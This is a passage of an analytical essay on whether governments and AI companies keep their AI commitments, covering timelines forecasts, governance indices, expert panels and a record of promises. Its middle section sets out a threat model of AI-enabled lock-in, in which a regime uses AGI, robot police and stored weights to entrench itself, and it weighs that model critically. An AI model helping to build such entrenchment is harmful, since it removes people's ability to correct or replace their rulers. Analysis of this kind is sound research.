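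Companies can also lose customers, staff and money by being careless. Amodei uses this effect when hiring by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. He adds that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence.

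This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to work for an expensive pause, because a rival that keeps working gains time. Amodei's evidence comes from his own conversations, and Anthropic has an interest in believing that its success makes the industry safer.

Driverless cars are a better test of whether carelessness is expensive. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the incident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. Regulators and customers could punish Cruise because the harm was visible, one company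 was clearly responsible, and the rest of the industry could continue without it.

Courts can add to the cost by making companies pay for the harm they cause. The threat is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In the earlier example, even with full liability, shareholders would lose only $1 trillion from an $11 trillion disaster. A legislature could require insurance, but insurers have limited funds too.

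The prospect of a large penalty does not always change what managers do. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 and cost the company more than $20 billion. Its managers must have known that a crash would be extremely expensive, but a committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led them to cut costs and hold to the schedule. Regulators of frontier AI have much less experience than aviation regulators had, and its developers have far fewer past accidents to learn from.

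## Whether decades of reliability matter if AI changes the world in years

The evidence on laws, regimes and companies concerns reliability over decades. This evidence matters less if AI overtakes human experts before 2030, because the people in power then will make most of the important decisions. If the change takes until 2040 or later, new leaders will have to keep their predecessors' promises.

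### Forecasts and election dates

In 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Shih, shortened his forecast for when superintelligence would arrive. Early in the year he would probably have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects research to then speed up so much that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

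Patel takes some of his evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Patel also points to mathematics, where AI could barely do high school competition problems in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has noted that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful new questions. Patel thinks AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because developers mainly care whether a change makes their models better.

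In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like this progress. Patel agrees that today's models learn too poorly to replace office workers in general. But his forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office jobs, so the reader's experience is only weak evidence against it.

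Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil doubts that AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and little new data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it probably can.

Some invented numbers show why this disagreement matters. Suppose AI research has to double the efficiency of AI software ten times, and the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all ten take a little over two years. If each takes 20% more time than the one before, all ten take about 13 years. Researchers who have seen only the first doubling or two could easily disagree about which path they are on.

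Other researchers also expect fast change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the shortest timelines, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gave his in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. The forecasts cover somewhat different events, so the table lists each event separately.

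| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | US president at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year | Trump |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 | Trump |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Trump |
| Davidson | AI rapidly improving itself | About 50% within five years | Trump or his successor |
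| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, perhaps in 2027 | Trump or his successor |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Unknown |

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so Erdil and Kokotajlo in effect disagree about whether he will be president when AI overtakes human experts. If Kokotajlo is right, Xi will probably still lead China too, and who succeeds him matters much less. If full automation arrives at the end of 2040, Americans will have held four more presidential elections, and Xi will be 87.

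### What a short horizon changes

A commitment with a 2% yearly risk of reversal has a 96% chance of lasting the two years to the end of 2028, and one with a 10% risk has an 81% chance. Over the fourteen years to the end of 2040, the chances fall to 75% and 23%. The more durable commitment is therefore more likely to last by 15 percentage points over the shorter period and by 52 over the longer one.

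Even two years is long enough for many promises to fail. The Trump administration went from a hands-off approach to blocking the release of new models in less than eighteen months, and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted about two and a half years. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 can largely ignore whether policies survive elections, but still has to consider whether they would survive a sudden crisis or a rival's breakthrough.

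The forecast can also change whom it is best to rely on. Imagine one government with careful leaders and weak institutions, and another with ordinary leaders and strong institutions. The first has an 80% chance of handling advanced AI well if it arrives before 2029, but only a 40% chance after that, when other people are in charge. The second has a 60% chance at either time. If p is the chance that advanced AI arrives before 2029, the first government succeeds with probability

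0.8p + 0.4(1 − p),

which is more than 60% only if p is above 50%. At Erdil's 20%, the government with careful leaders has a 48% chance of success, so the one with strong institutions is the better choice. At 60%, which fits Kokotajlo's view, the careful leaders have a 64% chance and are slightly better. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a real plan in either case. But with these numbers, the gap between them is wide enough to reverse the choice.

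### From rules to individuals

Bostrom argues that a fast change would give individuals more power, because officials need time to draft and check a regulation, and many decisions about advanced AI will be unusual, speculative or highly technical. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which no government could run by regulation. The government has to trust commanders in the field to use their judgement.

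Davidson thinks technology and political crises might eventually move about ten times faster than they have in the past. A government that takes a day to make a decision would then lose as much ground as one that takes ten days now. To keep up, he thinks a country could either give more power to one trusted leader, which he considers extremely dangerous, or use AI to speed up democratic decisions. For example, two governments might each explain their needs to AI negotiators, receive a draft treaty within a day, and leave the final decision to their leaders. But the leaders would have to trust AI advice on a question about AI, with little time to check it.

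Very few people might know that a decision was needed. Davidson points out that a company could improve its software without building any new data centres for outsiders to notice. It might also keep its best models for its own research, because using them to build better ones would increase its lead. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control the most powerful technology in the world.

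Rules can still help if governments make them before the crisis. A law can specify who may approve a dangerous training run, who can dismiss that person, and what happens if nobody decides in time. Davidson wants an international agreement ready for when a pause in AI progress becomes necessary, though he does not think progress should necessarily pause today. Institutions also choose the people who will have to use judgement later. A country's long record of peacefully removing bad leaders is useful evidence even if AI arrives in two years, as long as the next chance to remove one comes soon enough.

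Bostrom intends his investor-owned company only for the years before full superintelligence. He hopes that by the time superintelligence arrives, people will see more clearly what they need and will have superintelligent advisers to help them. On this view, an institution has to last only until a better one can replace it, rather than for decades, and must then give up its power. The replacement could take two years or fourteen, and the people who run the institution may not want to leave.

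### How AI could keep a regime in place

They might even be able to stay permanently. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and that AI-run institutions could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This leaves open whether anyone would do it.

MacAskill describes how a dominant government might do this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It would first train an AGI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of robot soldiers and police, which would stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places to protect it from destruction. The other AI systems would have to keep learning, so the government would regularly reload the original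 AGI to check that they still had the right goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Such a system could remove three common causes of political change: death, succession and defection. AI does not age, and medicine developed with its help might keep human rulers alive much longer. A successor could not quietly adopt new goals if the original AGI judged every successor. Robot soldiers designed to obey would not join a coup.

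The history of dictatorships suggests that ending defection would matter most. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) separates the threat that the public poses to dictators from the threat posed by the elites who help them rule. Of the dictators in its data who served between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed over 40% of all the dictators.

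A leader's death is a much weaker threat to a regime, since most regimes survive it. Good Authority reports that autocrats who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. In the cases Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied, the regime fell within a year of the leader's death 13% of the time. At that rate, and with no other threats, a regime would have an even chance of surviving five deaths, or about 80 years if each leader ruled for 16. But a regime can survive its leader's death and still abandon his policies, as China did after Mao, so an immortal ruler would make policies last longer even where the regime was already safe.

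### The weakest step

Storing an AGI's goals is easier than applying them to new questions. If an AGI had nine copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage every year, and technicians repaired any damaged copy by comparing it with the others, most of the copies would be damaged in the same year only about once in 80 million years. However, all nine would make the same mistake about a question that the founders never considered. If such a mistake had a 1% chance of changing the goals each year, the goals would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

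The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias. He writes that cities, nations and companies can last a very long time, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep modifying it and it stops working well. An AGI that never learned anything new could keep its goals fixed, but it would become a poor judge of systems that had learned far more.

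A regime with rivals would have to keep learning. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but is less likely to remove competition between societies. A government in complete control at home could still lose a war. The argument's weakest step is therefore the assumption that a regime can keep up with its rivals without changing its goals.

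Karnofsky suggests several ways this competition might end. The first country to automate research might make the equivalent of several centuries of progress in a short time, the great powers might agree to divide up territory, or defence might become much easier than attack. The first outcome is most plausible if AI improves itself very quickly. In the slower world that Erdil expects, rivals would have more time to catch up. A fast change therefore makes lock-in more likely and leaves less time to prevent it.

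A regime could do great harm without lasting for millions of years. Obedient soldiers and police might protect a national government from coups for fifty years, even if it had foreign rivals and its goals slowly changed. MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first decade and that risk halves each decade afterward, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting 200 years would be only 12%.

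### When durability is dangerous

Durability is valuable only if an institution is good or people can still correct it. A lasting safety agency with sensible rules would be a great achievement, but one with bad rules would be worse than a fragile agency with the same rules, which might collapse before it did much damage. MacAskill adds that rulers with advanced AI might not need to frighten their subjects into obedience. If they could design the values of the next generation, most of the population might sincerely support them, and the rulers would never learn from protests that they were wrong.

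Defenders of strong institutions reply that a fragile institution may fall to something worse. Karnofsky notes that an open society has many chances to become closed over a long period, whereas even a few years under rulers who want lock-in could make the closure permanent. If an open society had a 1% chance each year of falling under such rulers, it would have about a 50% chance of doing so within 69 years. An open society therefore needs some durable protections to stay open.

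MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson thinks this remedy could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because a central authority strong enough to stop countries from competing, or to hold off change while humanity debates its values, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Nearly every ruler, whether democratic or fascist, can also believe that giving up power is reckless because the other side might take over.

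These arguments add to the case for protecting the means of correcting policy more strongly than the policies themselves. They also support temporary terms for a joint AGI project, provided its members can still enforce the expiry date once AGI exists. Forethought expects people to design a better permanent government later, with more time to think and help from AI. It would also fix each country's share of the votes, because under one person, one vote, a country could gain control by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones.

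## How analysts measure reliability

Investors, aid agencies and researchers often compare governments using published scores. Many of these scores are composite indices, which are weighted sums of several indicators. No widely used index measures how well governments or companies keep their promises about AI, so analysts use related measures, such as the risk of a coup, the quality of regulation or the wording of a safety policy.

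### The World Bank's governance scores

The best-known scores are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate more than 200 economies on political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, control of corruption, and how far citizens can hold their government to account. The Bank combines 35 existing sources rather than collecting new data (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Of these sources, 14 are surveys of households or companies and 21 are based on the views of experts.

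The Bank's staff first convert every answer to a number between 0 and 1, then average the answers that each source gives on each topic. They treat the result as an imperfect reading of the true quality of government. For country c, source k and year t, the model is

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) · [g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t)].

Here y is the source's rating, g is the true quality, and ε is the source's error. The numbers α and β correct for sources that rate more harshly or spread countries further apart. If σ²(k) is the variance of a source's errors, its weight is

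w(k) = [1/σ²(k)] / [1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources],

so more precise sources count for more. The standard deviation of the final estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the same denominator. The Bank publishes a 90% range that extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side.

Suppose nine sources cover a country, roughly the typical number, and each has an error variance of 0.5. Each source then has a weight of 2/19, or about 11%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.23, so the range is the estimate plus or minus 0.38, on a scale that usually runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

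Ranges this wide make many comparisons inconclusive. In 2024 the ranges overlapped for 45% of country pairs on political stability and 31% on the rule of law. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises readers not to treat such pairs as different, and adds that most year-to-year changes are too small to be meaningful. Only about 14% of countries changed significantly over two decades, so an index like this is a poor way to detect a policy reversal that takes one day.

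Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on their choices. The scores barely changed when they left out any one source or gave every source the same weight. But these tests cannot reveal an error that most of the sources share. Experts who read the same news, or who assume that rich countries are well governed, may agree for the wrong reasons. The model would then give them more weight and report a range that is too narrow.

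The Bank revised its method in December 2025. It had set the world average to zero every year, so if government had worsened equally everywhere, no country's score would have changed. The new method lets the average move and adds a scale from 0 to 100. The team also removed 27 political indicators, some because research had not firmly linked them to economic outcomes. An indicator that predicted broken promises but not economic development might be removed for the same reason.

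### What "political stability" leaves out

The World Bank's political stability score measures the chance that someone will challenge or replace a government by "violent, coercive, or unconstitutional means", so it is a weak measure of policy continuity. Most of the indicators in the Bank's *Political Stability (PV)* (2025) cover armed conflict, terrorism, riots, political killings and election violence.

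One indicator does concern continuity: the World Economic Forum asks business executives how far their government ensures a stable policy environment. But this is one of 14 sources for the score. In the example with nine sources, if the executives' rating fell by one point on the Bank's scale and nothing else changed, the country's score would fall by only 0.11, well within the margin of 0.38. Another indicator, "government stability", comes from the PRS Group, a political-risk rating company. It depends partly on whether a government can carry out its programme, so a president who easily scrapped a predecessor's AI rules might even raise the country's rating.

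*Political stability*, a ranking based on the Bank's data, gives the 2024 scores of seven large democracies. Japan came first with 1.13. It changed prime minister that year, but a peaceful change does not count against a country. The United States scored −0.1, close to the long-run world average of zero. Its score fell between 2000 and 2002, but the Bank attributes that to fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not to any change in American politics.

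Those scores predate the reversals in American AI policy since January 2025. Later scores may not reflect them either, because revoking an executive order on AI does not normally cause violent unrest. The Bank's measure of government effectiveness is more relevant because it covers the credibility of a government's decisions, though it concerns policy in general rather than AI.

### Experts on courts and legislatures

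Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, measures the limits on leaders more directly. It usually asks at least five experts to rate each country on each question that requires judgement. One question is how often the government obeys important rulings of the highest court when it disagrees with them.

Experts may use the same scale differently, so that what one calls "usually" another calls "about half the time". V-Dem therefore asks many of them to also rate short descriptions of invented countries, and some to rate several real ones. A statistical model uses these overlapping ratings to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. V-Dem publishes its estimate for each country with a range of uncertainty.

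Researchers dispute whether experts' standards have changed over time. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although experts' ratings fell. The ratings may have fallen because experts became more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss subtler damage, and said they had found little sign of growing pessimism among experts.

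V-Dem's ratings of courts and legislatures are better evidence about credible commitments than the World Bank's stability score, but they can still be misleading. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can fully obey the Supreme Court while firing the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. The United States would then get a high rating for obeying the courts even though its AI rules had weaker protection.

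### Scores made for AI

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which rates how well governments are placed to use AI for public benefit. The 2025 edition covers 195 governments. It measures the capacity of the government, the technology sector and the country's data and infrastructure. The United States came first in the 2024 edition, published weeks before President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. That ranking was reasonable as a measure of capacity, because the country still had its companies, engineers and data centres after the revocation, but it did not indicate whether the order would last.

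Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a way to score what a government's AI policy provides on paper. An evaluator lists the laws, orders and official guidance in force on a chosen date, then scores them on 25 criteria in five categories. Each criterion has several parts, which the evaluator scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
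| 1 | A search finds no relevant provision |
| 2 | The policy mentions the issue but makes no specific commitment |
| 3 | There is a concrete but incomplete provision |
| 4 | The policy clearly explains how the commitment works |
| 5 | The policy specifies the commitment in detail, including who is responsible |

The evaluator must cite a provision for each score and mark a part "not scorable" if the evidence is missing. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored whole countries, but they give example scores for legal force. The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would get a 2.

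The criterion for long-term governance covers the security of the AI supply chain, including less dependence on foreign suppliers, and ways to adapt the rules as AI advances. It does not cover whether a rule would survive an election, and procedures that make rules easier to adapt could also make them easier to reverse.

The default weights give this criterion 4% of the total, and the independence and authority of the oversight body count for about 0.8%. If a regulator's score on that measure fell from 5 to 1, the country's overall score would fall by 0.03. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the separate categories before the total. Their method could be more useful for studying durability if evaluators repeated it, because each major change produces a new dated version. Comparing the American rules of 19 January 2025 with those of 21 January would show what the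 new president had removed.

Companies have a separate scorecard, the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark. A panel of outside experts grades developers in six areas, including safety frameworks, company governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got a D or D−. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, which probably influenced its choice of areas to grade.

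Anthropic had the highest score in that edition and dropped its pledge to pause about two months later. One case doesn't prove that the grades are uninformative, since Anthropic may still have been the most careful company. But the experts graded existing policies, and even a well-written policy can be easy to change.

| Measure | Political stability | Public trust | Profit pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
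| World Bank's stability score | Directly | No | No |
| V-Dem | Partly, through limits on leaders | No | No |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Very little | No | No |
| Framework by Prabhakar and colleagues | Partly, through a regulator's independence and funding | Only official steps meant to earn trust | Only incentives and penalties in official policy |
| AI Safety Index | No | No | Partly, through company governance |

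None of these measures directly shows how much people trust a government or company to steer AI. An analyst would have to add survey results, whose rankings can change with the wording of the question.

### How weights can change the winner

Suppose an analyst scores two countries from 0 to 1 on stability, public trust and regulatory quality.

| | Stability | Trust | Regulatory quality | Average with equal weights | Average with double weight on trust |
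|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Country A outscores country B when all three factors have equal weights, but not when trust counts twice as much as each of the others. If w is the weight on trust and the other two factors share the rest equally, A scores 0.85 − 0.55w and B scores 0.55 + 0.25w. B therefore leads whenever trust has more than 37.5% of the weight. Equal weights give trust 33.3%, so a small and easily defended increase reverses the result.

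The ranking also depends on how analysts combine the scores. An average lets A's high stability score offset its low trust score. If a policy can last only when all three factors are present, it makes more sense to multiply the scores and take the cube root. That gives A 0.60 and B 0.62, so B ranks higher even with equal weights.

Errors in the scores add further doubt. If each of the six numbers has an independent standard error of 0.1, the difference between the two equally weighted averages has a standard error of about 0.08. The measured difference is only 0.03. With no other information, the chance that A is really ahead is about two in three.

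An index can give a factor so little weight that it barely affects the total. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, includes the World Bank's stability score in its index of national power in Asia, but the score has only 0.29% of the total weight (Lowy Institute, *Political stability*, 2026). A country that fell from the best possible stability score to the worst would lose less than a third of a point out of 100. That may be sensible for an index of power, since an unstable country can still have a large army, but it makes the total a poor guide to whether a country is a reliable partner.

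The World Bank avoids this problem by not combining its six scores. It says a single number would be too broad to interpret, and the error in a total is hard to calculate because many sources contribute to several scores. An analyst who needs a total should also publish the separate scores and show which weights would change the ranking.

### Scenarios and expert panels

Scores describe the present or the recent past. To think about changes that have not happened yet, analysts also write scenarios. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, a publication of the American research institute RAND, describe four that differ in who controls AI development:

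- American companies lead, with little regulation.
- The American government takes control, perhaps together with allies.
- Three Chinese organisations surprise the world with a breakthrough.
- Governments, companies and universities form an international consortium.

They discussed these scenarios with technologists, policymakers and scholars, who agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released a model with strong reasoning. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. China has not overtaken the United States, but a government that had prepared for the Chinese scenario would have been readier than one that relied on the experts' forecast.

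An analyst can test a promise against each scenario. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might protect the company's purpose while private companies lead, but it would matter much less if the government took control. An American promise to share AI with allies might hold within a consortium but fail after a Chinese breakthrough. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so a promise that holds in three of the four does not therefore have a 75% chance of lasting.

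The Delphi method collects expert judgement more systematically. Researchers send experts a questionnaire, usually show them a summary of everyone's answers, and then ask them to reconsider. The experts do not know who gave which answer, so a famous participant has less influence over the rest. In a variant called a Policy Delphi, researchers look for the full range of opinions instead of agreement.

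For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi on European AI policy in mid-2024. They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part, mainly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both.

In the second round, 18 experts rated what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes. Twelve thought it very important that regulators have enough resources for enforcement, and another three thought it somewhat important. Enforcement resources were rated higher than any other factor, including the wording of the law. In the first round, 86% of the experts considered strong international institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% considered them likely.

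The panel was less concerned about technical standards, which ten of the 18 experts rated as important. Yet officials later postponed the Act's high-risk duties, citing unfinished standards. The experts were judging what would keep the law useful, not whether it would start on time, but the postponement shows that unfinished supporting work can delay when a law takes effect.

With 18 answers, one person's opinion changes a result by almost six percentage points. Only three of the 41 completed questionnaires came from industry, which may help explain why 80% of the panel opposed continuing to rely on companies to regulate themselves. Ojanen and colleagues also let new people join in the second round and did not show them the full results of the first. The newcomers brought in more views, but the study cannot show whether the experts would have changed their minds after seeing one another's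 answers.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Political scientists can predict violent instability fairly well. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Jack Goldstone and colleagues, 2010) presents a model based on a few facts about each country, including regime type and infant mortality. The model distinguished countries heading for instability from the others two years in advance, with more than 80% accuracy.

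Even an accurate model gives many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 countries are heading for a crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the rest. It will flag 16 countries that have a crisis and 196 that do not. A flagged country therefore has about an 8% risk of crisis, compared with 2% for the average country. That difference is useful to an insurer, but a warning is a weak reason to dismiss a government's promises.

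The Bank's broader governance scores tend to be higher in richer countries, and Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that good government helps cause growth. But Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in *Growth and Governance* (2007) that a few years of strong growth can also make businesspeople think better of their government. In that case, the scores partly reflect past growth rather than predict future growth.

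A July 2026 study by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, found little predictive value in AI readiness. It compared the 2023 Oxford Insights index with four other sources, including measures of digital government and internet access. The five mostly ranked countries alike, and a single common factor explained about 76% of the variation. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because several of the sources measure similar things, such as infrastructure and skills.

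Countries with higher readiness also did better on proxies for good government and diplomatic capacity. To find out whether readiness came first, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues followed countries from 2019 to 2023 and looked for improvements after readiness rose, and for changes after each country adopted its first national AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain, so the researchers interpret readiness as a capacity that might bring influence later and do not claim that it does now.

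Five years may be too short to see an effect. One of the main outcome measures, the United Nations' index of digital government, comes out every two years, so the period included only two new editions. The study also measured influence and public services, not whether governments kept their promises. A government could gain diplomatic influence by making attractive AI promises that it later breaks.

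### A record of promises

A better assessment would start by recording, for each promise, its exact wording, when keeping it became a disadvantage, what happened next, and who could reverse it. The table applies this method to five cases.

| Promise | When keeping it became costly | What happened | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | As rivals began selling AI to the military | Dropped in 2025 | Google |
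| Anthropic's pledge to pause | As models improved and rivals stayed close | Dropped in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | When the Pentagon threatened it in 2026 | Kept | Anthropic, or perhaps the government by compulsion |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | As the 2026 deadline approached | Postponed | The EU's Parliament and member governments |
| Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research | When scientists became able to reach it | Kept so far | Parliament |

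Anthropic kept one costly promise and dropped another in the same month, so a single reliability score for the company would leave out the most useful information.

Promises that are easy to keep should count for little. Suppose a company has kept 18 of its 20 promises, but only four were hard to keep and it broke two of those. It kept 90% of its promises overall but only 50% of the hard ones. Four cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, two successes in four leave a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 19% and 81%.

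Analysts would have to choose the promises before knowing the results, or they would tend to pick famous failures. The dated lists that Prabhakar and colleagues recommend would help. If an institution changed a promise, analysts should also note whether it followed a procedure it had announced in advance and gave evidence for the change. Otherwise a government that openly corrected a bad safety rule would get the same mark as one that quietly stopped enforcing a good one.

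Analysts also need to record how much it cost to keep a promise. A company that gave up $10 million to keep a promise has shown something about its priorities, but not that it would give up $10 billion.
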